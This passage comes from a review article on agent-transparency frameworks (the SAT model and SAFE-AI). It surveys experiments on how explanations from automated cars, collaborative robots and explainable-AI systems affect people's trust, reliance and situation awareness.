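- second level: "Pedestrian has an intention to cross the street";
- third level: "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian".

Anyone who reads that a running pedestrian intends to cross can already foresee a collision. Avetisyan and colleagues offer this explanation, and it fits the equal awareness scores. It doesn't fully explain why trust was lower with three levels than with two, since a redundant message shouldn't reduce trust.

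The wording of the third message may be to blame. In their framework, the third level describes what would happen if the car did not act as it does, so the 90% presumably refers to a car that fails to brake. The message leaves out that condition, so a rider could easily think the car is about to hit someone, and then see it stop safely. The Army report's advice to state the chance of success, not of failure, applies here too. "Stopping in time for a pedestrian" would have been calmer and probably more accurate.

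### Which of these studies test the SAT model?

Avetisyan and colleagues used a framework related to the SAT model, so their experiment did not test the SAT model itself. They based their levels on Endsley's account of situation awareness and Sanneman and Shah's framework for explainable AI, and do not cite the Army report.

None of the three messages about the pedestrian mentions what the car is doing, which is SAT Level 1 information. "Running pedestrian detected" describes something the car has perceived. That is closer to a belief, which Cha and colleagues put under SAT Level 2. The finding that one level raised awareness as much as three therefore isn't evidence for a display with SAT Level 1 alone.

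Koo and colleagues' study is further from the model, since they chose "how" and "why" first and used Endsley's theory afterwards to interpret the results. Some later driving research draws directly on the Army report, and two of the experiments below take their levels from it. Hou and Deng, who apply the model to drivers, at one point use a different name for it, "scenario-based System Transparency Theory".

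### Forecasts that riders can use

The most direct test is *The Impact of Transparency on Driver Trust and Reliance* (2024), from Tongji University in Shanghai. Thirty-six people rode in a simulated car at SAE Level 4, where the car handles hazards itself and the person need not supervise. One group saw only the car's current action on a bird's-eye view of the road. A second group also saw a projection of what would happen, which is the combination the Army report proposed for people short of time (SAT Levels 1 and 3 without Level 2). A third group saw the action, the reason and the projection.

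Each person did a number-matching task on the centre screen until the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a truck parked across the road. The display appeared when the automated car was either 130 or 260 metres from the truck, or about 6 or 12 seconds away at 78 km/h. The car would steer round the truck by itself, but people could press a button to take over if they felt unsafe. The researchers counted leaving the car in control as reliance.

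Both groups that saw projections trusted and relied on the car more than the group that saw only its action. This suggests that a projection can be useful without the reasons behind it. But no group saw SAT Levels 1 and 2 without a projection, so any additional information might have had the same effect. With about twelve people in each group, the experiment was also too small to detect a modest difference between the two displays that included projections.

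Brandt, Wilbrink and Oehl (2024), in *Transparent internal human-machine interfaces in highly automated shuttles*, gave riders a different kind of forecast. They asked 49 people online to imagine a driverless shuttle that stops because a car is blocking the road and then gets help from a remote operator. Everyone rated five versions of the shuttle's display, each of which added something to the one before:

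- With nothing about the stop, people rated their understanding and ability to predict the shuttle at 2.78.
- With "Obstacle detected", the rating rose to 3.39.
- A note that the shuttle had asked for technical assistance took it to 3.56.
- The expected delay took it to 3.86.
- A progress bar with the next steps took it to 4.13.

Only "Obstacle detected" made a clear difference on its own. The note and the delay together produced another clear gain. When people imagined being late for a meeting, they considered the delay and the arrival time more important. A rider can't predict either by looking out of the window, whereas viewers of the pedestrian video could see the danger coming.

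Brandt and colleagues took the idea of levels from the Army report but applied it loosely. They put "Obstacle detected" on the first level, although it belongs under SAT Level 2 because it gives the reason for the stop. They also measured only how well people felt they understood the shuttle and didn't test whether they actually understood it. Because everyone saw all five versions, some may have guessed that the fuller displays were supposed to score higher.

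### Wrong explanations of good driving

In these experiments, the explanations were correct. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) tested incorrect ones. 232 people, mostly young adults, watched short simulated rides in which the car always drove properly. Each person saw nine situations in three versions that differed only in the explanation. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the correct version said so in text and speech. The second version gave a wrong reason (a cyclist), and the third also gave a wrong action (merging right).

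| Rating | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Confidence fell by almost another half point when the car announced an action that would have caused a crash if carried out. This result, in the last row, surprised Kaufman and colleagues because the driving was identical.

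Whether this is a mistake on the riders' part depends on where the explanation comes from. If the same software steers the car and explains its driving, a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist has a perception problem, and riders should worry about the next junction. If a separate program writes the explanations, the error may reveal nothing about the driving. The participants couldn't tell which was the case. Repeating the clips probably also drew attention to the errors, because nothing else changed. Because nobody rode without explanations, the experiment shows the downside of wrong explanations but not the benefit of correct ones.

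Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when vague wording hides such errors in *A Transparency Paradox?*. Thirty-nine people took three virtual-reality rides of roughly four minutes each, and the car drove safely in all of them. On one ride, the spoken explanations used general words such as "vehicle", "road user" and "traffic sign". On the other two, the explanations were detailed, and the researchers edited them so that one of 22 was wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 were wrong on the other. In one wrong explanation, the car said it was moving because the traffic light was switched off, when the light was green.

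| Explanations | Feeling of safety (1–7) | Anxiety (1–7) | Wish to take over (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Detailed, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Detailed, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Riders were clearly more anxious when half of the detailed explanations were wrong. They felt about as safe with vague explanations as with detailed ones that were nearly all correct, so the results don't support the claim in Omeiza and colleagues' abstract that vague explanations lowered the feeling of safety.

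A car can announce "Road user ahead" whether or not it can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist, so a manufacturer with a poor perception system could keep its riders calm by making the explanations less specific. This should worry anyone who treats a feeling of safety as the goal. By the Army report's standard, the anxious riders may have been better informed, although the errors in this experiment never affected the driving.

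Riders may also ask questions. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, adapted Sanneman and Shah's levels to passengers and tested the approach on five scenes from real driving videos, using LLaVA, an early open model that answers questions about images. The model gave reasonable answers to ordinary questions. When a question contained a false assumption, such as that the car was turning, the model's answer accepted the assumption and gave a made-up reason. Newer models may well do better.

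Twenty people then judged the answers. They spotted nearly all the false ones, but they could see the correct action, which a rider with poor eyesight or one looking at a phone could not. Seventeen said incorrect answers would affect how safe they felt.

### Is more trust a good result?

In the experiments by Avetisyan and colleagues and at Tongji, there was a legitimate reason for everything the car did, so more trust may have been the right response. The experiments can't show whether the explanations would have helped people recognise a car they should trust less, because neither included such a car.

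The researchers based the Tongji scenario on a real collision in which an automated vehicle accelerated into a parked truck after the car ahead had changed lanes. Their simulated car always avoided the truck, and they told participants that the automation was very reliable. If the display had projected a smooth lane change but the car had driven straight on, as the real car did, a person who trusted the projection would have been slower to take over, and the researchers would have counted the delay as reliance.

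Kaufman, Kirsh and Weibel (2024) set a better goal in *Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles*, a framework for riders that cites the Army report. They argue that safe travel requires calibrated reliance. Their main example, though, is an invented one about a nervous mother in an automated taxi in the rain. She isn't reassured when the car tells her that it has never crashed, but she relaxes when a display shows the vehicles it has detected and where they will probably go. The example works because they stipulate that the car can handle the conditions, but the same display could calm her just as well in a car that can't.

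Riders arguably don't need calibrated trust in a car where they can do nothing. A lift passenger doesn't assess the cable, and if regulators have established that a driverless taxi is safe, an explanation that merely reassures people does some good and little harm. This argument is less convincing where the rider can take over or press a stop button, as at Tongji, or is deciding whether to travel in heavy fog.

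Higher trust also may not change what people do. In *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, Tanevska, Ratheesh Kumar and colleagues (2025) showed 206 people online either a simple or a detailed dashboard. Participants viewed still images of two drives and chose what they would do at each stage, from nothing to taking control. In the first drive, another car cut in dangerously on a highway. In the second, the automated car slowed down on a suburban street before the reason, a school, came into view.

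The type of road clearly affected people's choices, but the amount of information did not. On the highway, 34% of previously relaxed people with the detailed dashboard took control when the other car cut in, compared with 20% of those with the simple one. Among people who were already alert, fewer took control with the detailed dashboard (33%) than with the simple one (52%). *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025), a short paper with preliminary findings from the same project, reports that the amount of information did affect trust. If so, it affected the trust people reported in a questionnaire but hardly affected their decisions, though they made those decisions about pictures.

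Researchers still rely heavily on passengers' own ratings. *When2Talk* (2026), which asks when an in-car agent should speak, builds its trust score from passengers' confidence in the agent's timing and their views of how reliable and trustworthy it was. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) adds a necessary comparison between a car that makes errors and one that doesn't. A test of explanations could make the same comparison with and without each SAT level, and check whether the display widens the gap in trust between the two cars. Kunze and colleagues came close to this design when they tested their heartbeat display in varying fog.

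## How far has the model reached industrial robots?

Researchers have built very few displays for industrial robots based on the levels of the SAT model, although the model seems well suited to them. A worker next to a robot arm needs to know what the machine will do next more urgently than a rider in an automated car does, because the arm may move to where the worker is standing.

The clearest use is in *Designing Intent* (Chiossi, Rasch and colleagues, 2025), which proposes applying the model's levels to a collaborative robot, or cobot, but includes no experiment. Cobots work close to people instead of behind a safety fence. In the paper's example, a worker holds a part in place while the cobot drills or fastens it.

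*Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) maps a working display to the SAT levels, but the display is for people who direct several mobile robots through augmented reality. One mode draws each robot's status and heading over the robot, another puts panels and a log of other operators' commands at the edges of the screen, and a third does both. The modes differ in both what information they show and where they show it, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of one SAT level. A follow-up with 28 students, *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (2021), tested similar modes for controlling robots from a distance.

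*The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared SAT Level 1 with SAT Level 2, but its participants supervised vehicles and a vessel on a screen. None of these experiments added one SAT level at a time for a worker standing beside an industrial robot.

### What the levels mean beside a robot arm

A worker who uses a cobot shares its space and may repeat the same few steps all day, unlike an operator who supervises distant vehicles. After many repetitions, the worker knows the cobot's goal and gains little from a display that repeats it. The useful information is what has changed, such as a new path or a pause.

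Repetition also makes people less attentive. *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, a systematic review, links monotonous work and rare errors to a decline in vigilance. A worker who has watched the arm take the same path hundreds of times will probably stop watching and be badly prepared when it takes a different one.

| SAT Level | What it could cover beside a robot arm | How to show it without text |
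|---|---|---|
| 1 | the arm's next motion and the part it is about to pick up | a light on the robot, or motion that heads clearly towards the part |
| 2 | why the arm has paused or changed the order of work | a warning light for a simple reason, such as a person standing too close |
| 3 | where the arm will be, when it will finish and how likely it is to drop the part | a projected path, a progress bar, or a signal that grows with the robot's certainty |

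SAT Levels 1 and 3 are hard to separate for a robot arm. The arm's planned path is an intention, which belongs to SAT Level 1, but it is also a good forecast of where the arm will be in two seconds, which belongs to SAT Level 3. SAT Level 3 adds most when the outcome could differ from the plan, for example when the gripper may not hold an oily part.

Chiossi and colleagues divide the levels differently. They describe each message by its SAT level, its planning horizon (immediate action, short-term plan or long-term goal) and the sense it uses. A flashing light that announces the next movement is at SAT Level 1. A vibration that means the robot is ready to move in step with the worker is at SAT Level 2, although it gives no reason. The spoken sentence "I will now assemble the left panel" is at SAT Level 3, although it states an intention.

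Their examples all pair immediate actions with SAT Level 1, short-term plans with Level 2 and long-term goals with Level 3. A designer who already knows the planning horizon therefore learns little more from the level. In the Army's version, the level and the planning horizon are separate, since a robot could give a reason for its next movement or for its plan for the whole shift.

This affects their advice about overload. They suggest prioritizing SAT Level 1 when work is fast, and adding SAT Level 3 only when the worker has attention to spare. That is sensible for long-term plans, but it would be poor advice if it led a designer to remove a forecast of where the arm is about to swing, which a worker needs most when the work is fast.

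### Light, projection and motion

A worker with both hands on a part can't easily read a screen. *A Literature Survey of How to Convey Transparency in Co-Located Human–Robot Interaction* (2023) covers 71 papers about many kinds of robots and finds that 49 used visuals, 24 used text, 20 used speech and only six used touch. Some robots projected laser light onto the floor to show their intended direction and speed. Another had a soft sleeve around its arm that inflated to show how certain it was of a decision, a rare example of conveying the uncertainty in SAT Level 3 without numbers or words.

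A robot can also show its intent through its movement, which roboticists call legible when an observer can tell from it what the robot intends. If two parts lie close together, the most direct paths to them may look the same at first, so a legible movement takes a less direct path that reveals the target sooner. The worker can identify the target without looking away from the arm, though the movement may take longer.

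*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tests this idea in shared control, where a person and software steer a robot arm together. Fifteen people used a game controller to guide the arm to one of two small boxes 8 centimetres apart. The software has to infer which box the person wants, and the arm's motion shows its guess, so the person can correct a wrong guess before the arm arrives.

This experiment also shows why Army-style tests are difficult with real machines. The researchers interrupted simulated trials to ask questions about transparency, but omitted them with the physical arm because stopping it partway would disrupt the interaction and raise safety risks. They asked participants how intuitive the robot was and how well they had collaborated with it. SAGAT's pauses would cause the same problems with any moving arm.

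A robot can use motion and light to show what it will do, but rarely to explain a complicated plan. *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (2025) therefore combines lights with a screen. The lights signal anomalies, such as a person coming too close, and the screen shows the planned cut. A worker can drag the cut to a better place before the robot makes it. This design is the closest of these to the Army's planning task, because the worker can change a proposed action and may see something about the meat that the robot has missed.

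*ReachVox* (2025) uses virtual reality to show where a robot arm can reach while a person positions an engine for a job such as spot welding. The arm's reach constrains its plan, so it fits SAT Level 2, and the display shows it as a shape in space rather than in words. In a pilot with six people, a preview of the arm's movement helped them decide where they could safely be, but interviews showed that the preview had serious shortcomings for the engine task.

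### What the experiments found

Glawe, Kremer and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Human Autonomy after Cobot Failures*, tested the effects of showing people a message after a cobot fails. Thirty-nine people worked in a virtual warehouse, pulling a lever to make a cobot fetch a package from a shelf. The cobot succeeded in two of the six tasks. In the other four, it failed to grip the package or knocked over a shelf, and participants had to climb a staircase to get the package themselves. After half of the failures, a screen beside the cobot showed information about the failure and the next steps.

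After each task, participants rated their trust and their sense of autonomy (how far they felt they were acting by their own choice) on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Event | Trust | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| No failure (average of two tasks) | 4.04 | 4.34 |
| Failed grip, no message | 2.79 | 3.51 |
| Failed grip, message | 2.93 | 3.71 |
| Shelf knocked over, no message | 2.35 | 3.34 |
| Shelf knocked over, message | 2.76 | 3.64 |

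On these averages, the message restored about a fifth of the lost trust and about a quarter of the lost autonomy. Glawe and colleagues treat the recovery of trust as a benefit, which is doubtful when the cobot has just knocked over a shelf. The gain in autonomy is more clearly a benefit, because knowing what to do next helps a person whether or not the cobot is reliable. The experiment did not test whether the message made people safer or faster. Most participants were young and had never worked with a cobot, and 36 of the 39 did not work in production.

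The message came only after the failure. A forecast at SAT Level 3 would warn the worker of a possible grip failure in time to step back or take over.

In *Working with Industrial Cobots*, 124 people in an online study watched videos of cobots that differed in their error rates and the information that came with them. More transparency made the cobots seem safer and more intelligent. On a real production line, a worker who feels safer may stand closer to the cobot.

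More information is not always more welcome, though. *An analysis of the role of different levels of exchange* compares displays, some of which use holograms, for a person cooperating with a robot. Of 24 users, 16 commented that the simpler of two visual displays provided essential information, and 10 said this of the fuller one. Nineteen commented that the simpler display gave accurate information about the system's status, compared with 14 for the fuller one. These counts show what people chose to mention, not how well they understood the robot.

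A robot can become harder to work with when it reveals more about itself. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (2023) describes an experiment in which a person and a robot arm took turns adding blocks to a tower. The team gained half a point when both chose the same block and lost half a point otherwise. People scored higher with an opaque robot than with a transparent one. The transparent robot changed its choice of block to reveal what kind of partner it was, which may have made its next choice harder to predict.

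That would not count as a good display under the SAT model, because it improves one kind of understanding but makes projection worse. The robot had to use a move in the task to send its message. A light could have conveyed the same information without affecting the choice of block.

Of these experiments, only the one by Xu and colleagues reported clear gains from a specific SAT level, and it resembles the Army's work more than factory work. Twenty-two students checked an assistant's recommendations for assigning unmanned vehicles and monitored a system that kept a vessel on course. At Level 1, the assistant gave only its recommendation, and the vessel system only marked abnormal values. At Level 2, the assistant also showed how it had calculated its scores, and the vessel system analysed the values to help with diagnosis.

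Accuracy rose from about 75% to 82%, and self-rated situation awareness also rose. Workload fell from about 42 to 36 on a standard questionnaire, probably because the students had less to work out themselves with the fuller display. They had the formulas for the scores in both conditions, but only SAT Level 2 showed the calculation. The result is good evidence for that interface, but it doesn't show that people find reasons easy to process.

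### How roboticists read the model

The model has few direct uses partly because roboticists mean several things by transparency. Alonso and de la Puente (2018), in *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, call it a "suitcase-like" word and sort its meanings. Some researchers use it to mean that a person can observe and predict the robot, and others use it to mean that the robot explains itself. Exoskeleton designers call a machine transparent if it follows the wearer's movements without resistance the wearer can feel, even if it gives the wearer no information.

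Alonso and de la Puente classify the SAT model under transparency as a property of the interface. They describe its levels as helping a user perceive the robot's state, goals and progress, comprehend its reasoning and limitations, and project its success or failure from past performance. They trace the model to Endsley but omit its roots in BDI agents. On their reading, a designer could use the levels for any robot with a display.

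*Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes the SAT model as dependent on the BDI framework and as domain-specific, meaning that it relies on knowledge of one agent's world and does not transfer to agents in other domains. This is probably too strict, since the takeover displays in cars used the model's levels, though loosely, without a BDI program.

Later robotics research used the 2018 review's general idea of transparency more than the SAT model's levels. The 2023 survey uses the review's definition of transparency as understanding "what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next", which is close to the SAT model's three questions. It sorts robots by the senses they use and by whether the explanation is built into the robot or added from outside. Only 24 of the 71 papers it covers measured whether people understood the robot.

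*Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) also doesn't follow the SAT model's levels. Its questionnaire has three factors, and one covers difficulty in understanding both a robot's objectives and its inner processes. The SAT model puts these on separate levels, but people may not experience them as separate.

Robotics also has an alternative to the SAT model, a 2013 framework by Lyons. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) names these as the two main approaches to agent transparency. Lyons distinguishes showing people information about the robot from showing them what information the robot has about them. The second kind matters in a shared workspace, where a worker may care more about whether a robot arm has detected their hand than about the reasons for its actions. A display could include this as one of the agent's beliefs under SAT Level 2, but the model does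 not single it out.

*How humans comply with a (potentially) faulty robot* tests the two kinds together. People received requests from an industrial robot that had only partial information and so could be wrong. Adding what the robot knew about the human changed how people complied, their trust and their sense of risk, but not their mental workload.

A robot can also use such information without displaying it. *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (2026) describes software that lets a mobile warehouse robot estimate whether a worker has noticed it. In a simulated 25-second encounter, the worker's estimated awareness score rose when the worker looked towards the robot and fell to zero when the worker looked away. The robot could use the score to decide when to slow down or give a warning, which would protect someone who never sees a display. But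 a worker who glances at the robot has probably only perceived it, and may still misjudge where it will go next.

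## How did the model enter explainable AI?

A display for a car or a robot can show the machine's planned movements, but much of the software in explainable AI has no plan to show. A program that reads chest X-rays, for instance, returns a label such as "pneumonia". The doctor decides what to do next, and mainly needs to know whether to believe the label.

The US defence research agency DARPA announced a programme called Explainable AI in 2016. In 2019 Gunning and Aha wrote that it aimed to create AI systems that can explain their rationale, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Computer scientists developed many techniques for producing explanations, but they had no agreed way to decide what an explanation should contain or to check whether it gave people what they needed.

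Sanneman and Shah proposed a framework for both tasks in 2020, based on Endsley's account of situation awareness. They say their approach is similar to the Army report's but applies to AI systems in general, including learned systems that do no planning. They expanded the framework and named it SAFE-AI in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (2022).

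### What it did, why, and what it would do otherwise

SAFE-AI has three levels of explanation, called XAI Levels 1 to 3 here because SAT levels and SA levels have the same numbers.

- XAI Level 1 covers what the system did or is doing, including the data it received and the result it returned.
- XAI Level 2 covers why the system did this in a particular case, and what that means for its goals.
- XAI Level 3 covers what the system will do next, what it would do in a similar situation, and what would have to change to get a different result.

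A person can use XAI Level 3 to reason forward or backward. In forward simulation, the person imagines a change to the input and predicts how the system would respond. In backward reasoning, the person starts with a desired result and works out which input would produce it.

Sanneman and Shah call the SAT model "agent-centric" because it starts from the kinds of information an agent can offer, whereas SAFE-AI starts from the user's job. A designer lists the user's goals, breaks them into smaller goals, identifies the decisions each one requires, and then works out what the user must know at each level to make those decisions. Endsley had already described this procedure, called goal-directed task analysis, for other kinds of system.

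Sanneman and Shah give the example of a rover that looks for water on another planet and uses a learned program to classify rocks. An engineer who looks after the rover needs to know its path, its battery level and how far it can still travel. A scientist needs to know the label the rover gave to a rock, the features that led to it, and whether the label would change in different light. Sanneman and Shah argue that the SAT model would cover the planning information but not the classifier's inputs, features and sensitivity to light, and that it might show each person more than they need.

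The point about the classifier is fair, since the Army designed its model for agents that plan. The point about excess information is weaker, because Chen and colleagues also warned about overloading operators and suggested leaving out SAT Level 2 when time is short.

The 2022 paper adds advice on workload and trust. The levels help a designer choose what to explain, while workload limits how much a person can take in at once and how often. Sanneman and Shah describe the evidence on the length of explanations as mixed. Some researchers suggest that shorter explanations are easier to interpret, but others found that completeness mattered more for accuracy and trust. Few researchers in explainable AI had measured workload, and Sanneman and Shah recommend doing so in future experiments.

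They agree with the Army report that the aim is calibrated trust. They add that a learned system may classify well but explain its classifications badly, so users need to know how reliably it does each. This problem hardly arises for a BDI program, which stores its goals and plans.

### Goals and beliefs change places

The two sets of levels look alike, but they sort some of the same information differently.

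| Information | SAT Level | XAI Level |
|---|---|---|
| The action or output | 1 | 1 |
| The agent's goals | 1 | 2 |
| The agent's beliefs about its surroundings | 2, according to Cha and colleagues | 1 |
| Constraints on the plan | 2 | 2 |
| Predicted outcomes of the agent's actions | 3 | 3 |
| What the system would do with different inputs | not included | 3 |

Sanneman and Shah moved goals to the second level because goals help explain actions. For example, a drone flies to the north gate because it is supposed to inspect the gate. They put beliefs on the first level because beliefs are inputs to the agent's decisions. Both choices are reasonable, but a "Level 1" display could show an agent's goals under one scheme and its sensor readings under the other. Results for the two displays therefore aren't comparable.

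The change to the third level matters more. SAT Level 3 is a forecast of the world, whereas XAI Level 3 is meant to help the user predict the system. For a robot, the two overlap a lot. For example, Sanneman and Shah list the rover's remaining battery after each possible task under XAI Level 3, and this is also a forecast of the world. For a program that only classifies, however, XAI Level 3 consists largely of counterfactuals, which describe how the output would change if the input changed.

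### Where the explanation methods fit

Sanneman and Shah also sort existing explanation methods by level. The table gives the main kinds.

| Method | How it works | XAI Level |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output display | It shows the data the system received and the result it returned. | 1 |
| LIME | It varies one input slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model that shows which features mattered most. | 2 |
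| Saliency map | It highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. | 2 |
| Concept-based explanation | A user defines a concept such as "striped" with example images, and the method measures how much it contributed to a classification. | 2 |
| Counterfactual | It finds a change to the input that would produce a different output. | 3 |
| Policy explanation for a robot | It summarises the conditions in which the robot takes each action, and uses this to answer questions about when it would act and why it did not. | 2 and 3 |

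Much of the research Sanneman and Shah reviewed belongs to XAI Level 2. Knowing why a system made one decision doesn't necessarily let a person predict the next, because the explanation may hold only for cases very similar to the first. LIME's simple model, for example, approximates the complex one only near the chosen input. An extension called SP-LIME picks a small set of representative cases to give a broader picture, but Sanneman and Shah doubt that this will always be practical for very complex systems. In 2020 they knew of no system that covered all three levels.

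The scheme also covers robot movement. Legible motion belongs to XAI Level 2 because it conveys the robot's goal. Predictable motion belongs to XAI Level 3 because it lets a person who already knows the goal anticipate how the robot will move.

The way people ask for reasons blurs the boundary between Levels 2 and 3. Someone who asks why a program chose one answer usually wants to know why it didn't choose another answer they have in mind. A good reply often mentions what would have made the difference, which is close to a counterfactual. Sanneman and Shah place an explanation at XAI Level 2 if it gives the factor that mattered, and at XAI Level 3 if it gives the size of the change that would alter the result.

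### A refused loan at each level

Suppose a bank uses a learned model to estimate the risk that an applicant will fail to repay a loan. The bank refuses applicants whose estimated risk is above 20%, but a loan officer can overrule the model. One applicant wants to borrow £10,000, and the model estimates a risk of 27%.

Sanneman and Shah propose testing explanations with SAGAT-style questions that cover only the AI system's behaviour. An experimenter could let the officer study the explanation, take it away, and ask one question for each level.

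| XAI Level | What the officer sees | SAGAT question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income £30,000, existing debt £12,000, risk 27%, application refused | What figure did the model use for the applicant's existing debt? | £12,000 |
| 2 | Existing debt raised the estimate most, followed by a short time in the current job | Which factor counted most against the applicant? | Existing debt |
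| 3 | With everything else unchanged, the model would approve the loan if existing debt were £7,500 or less | Would the model approve the loan if the applicant first paid off £3,000 of debt? | No |

Each level could help the officer in a different way. If the applicant paid off £6,000 last week, XAI Level 1 shows that the model is using an old figure. XAI Level 2 shows that the figure matters, and XAI Level 3 shows that correcting it would reverse the decision.

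Some of the right answers are easier to establish than others. An experimenter can check the debt figure in the records and the answer about paying off £3,000 by running the model again. The answer about the most important factor usually comes from a method such as LIME, which only approximates the model. An officer who answers correctly has understood the explanation, but the explanation may not be faithful to the model.

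The loan example also shows how far the third level has moved from the Army's version. The 27% is a forecast about the world, so it would belong to Level 3 of the SAT model, but SAFE-AI puts it at Level 1 because it is the system's output. The counterfactual about a debt of £7,500 describes only the model, not whether the applicant would be more likely to repay. An applicant who moved £5,000 of debt to a lender not covered by the model's data would get the loan but be no better able to afford it. A display at SAT Level 3 would instead show how uncertain the 27% is and what the bank could lose by lending.

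### A trial of SAGAT on explanations

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations improve all three kinds of awareness. Forty-eight people watched recordings of the video game Minecraft in which a person and a software-controlled partner worked together on a house. The partner gathered materials and made parts such as doors and stairs, but only the person could build.

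Everyone watched three episodes of about ten minutes, in random order. One gave no explanation, another described the partner's current behaviour in a short phrase, and the third showed the partner's decision rules as a tree with the current branch highlighted. Every two minutes, the experimenters interrupted the episode and asked three multiple-choice questions for each level, covering what the partner was doing, which features it considered, and what it would do next or with different inputs.

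The explanations made no clear difference to what people perceived, but they improved the higher levels of awareness. Paleja and colleagues point out that viewers could already see the game from both players' positions, so they didn't need help with the current situation. This supports the idea behind goal-directed task analysis that an explanation should supply what the person can't already see.

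The experiment was an unusually easy case, though, because the researchers had written the partner's rules by hand and each decision tree had only four possible outcomes. They could therefore reliably check answers to questions about the partner's reasons and fit its rules on one screen, neither of which is possible with a large learned system.

SAGAT's interruptions can also harm performance and increase stress, so Paleja and colleagues measured teamwork in a separate experiment. In that experiment, explanations helped novices but made experts perform worse. The awareness scores came from people who were only watching, so they don't show how much a person would take in while also playing.

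### Explanations for later, displays for now

Endsley, whose work supplied the levels, separates real-time transparency from backward-looking explainability, while SAFE-AI combines them. Endsley's *Explainable and Transparent AI* (2019) describes explainability as focused on why and separate from the system's actions, while transparency covers more of what the operator needs to know and is part of the normal display. Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* similarly says that displays of the present and near future support SA best, while explainable AI helps people build mental models, which are their general understanding of how a system works.

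The National Academies committee makes much the same distinction. It expects people who must act quickly to rely mostly on the display, and explanations mainly to improve their understanding for next time. When people have time to study an explanation, it can affect their decision directly.

Endsley's 2019 slides mention the Boeing 737 MAX 8, a good test case for decisions that must be made in seconds. In two crashes in 2018 and 2019, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A pilot would have no time to study a ranking of the software's inputs, but three short messages would be useful: the software is pushing the nose down, the two sensors disagree, and switching off the electric trim will stop it.

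These messages correspond to XAI Levels 1, 2 and 3. So explanations can include reasons and "what if" information even when time is short, as long as they are brief. The reasons that helped people in the RoboLeader experiment were also brief.

An officer reviewing an appeal against the refused loan has hours to decide, and can read which factors counted against the applicant, compare them with bank statements and try different figures. The explanation comes after the model's decision but before the officer's, so it can change the outcome. A live display adds little because the file doesn't change during the review. The officer still needs some of the information that Endsley assigns to transparency, particularly what data the model has and how reliable the model is.

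The distinction therefore works well as advice about timing, but less well as a way to divide content. Endsley's own list of what people need to understand in real time includes why the system is acting as it is. It also includes what the system will do in the near future, which belongs to XAI Level 3. A designer could use SAFE-AI to choose the information and the committee's distinction to decide when to show it.

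Learned systems make it harder to decide when to give users explanations, because developers may update these systems monthly, weekly or even daily. A user who studied an explanation last month may have an outdated idea of how the system works. According to the National Academies committee, some experts conclude that real-time displays will matter more for such systems. Others expect military users to be too busy to assess an AI system during a mission, and would provide the information in training and debriefing. The committee left the question to further research.

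### Inspecting engine parts

In *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (2021), Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues applied the levels to the inspection of aircraft engine parts, citing both the Army report and Sanneman and Shah. They spent 43 hours observing and interviewing eleven inspectors and running field experiments with them, then used the results to design explanations for software that would find and classify damage.

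The type of damage matters because the limits differ. A nick and a dent of the same size may not be equally acceptable, and a defect that is harmless in one zone of a part may be unacceptable in another. Inspectors tell a nick from a dent partly by feeling for raised metal around the edge. The proposed system has three layers:

- "What?" gives the type of defect and its zone, and highlights it on a photograph.
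- "Why?" marks the pixels that counted for and against each type of defect, using a method called SHAP that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.
- "What if?" changes settings such as exposure and contrast, and reports when the change would lead the software to name a different defect.

Cabour and colleagues say that these layers follow the SAT model, but the "What if?" layer comes from Sanneman and Shah's version. It shows the inspector how stable the label is, which is useful if poor lighting could make a nick look like a dent. SAT Level 3 would require a forecast about the part, such as whether the nick is likely to grow into a crack before the next inspection. An inspector deciding whether an engine part can go back into service might well value that forecast more.

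The proposal describes how a designer could derive the content of an explanation from an inspector's habits. Cabour and colleagues had not yet evaluated the explanations with users, so the proposal is not evidence that they work.

### Cars, agents and security alerts

Two of the passenger studies used Sanneman and Shah's levels. Avetisyan and colleagues saw the levels as a more systematic way to choose explanations than earlier studies of "how", "why" and "what" messages had used. Atakishiyev and colleagues tested answers that covered only XAI Levels 1 and 2.

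Other researchers draw directly on Endsley. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) credits Endsley for its three "transparency levels". Like SAFE-AI, it puts an agent's goals on the second level, but its third level, which contains planned actions and predicted outcomes, is closer to the Army's model. It also suggests that people doing a familiar task may need only the first level, because they can infer the rest from what they see.

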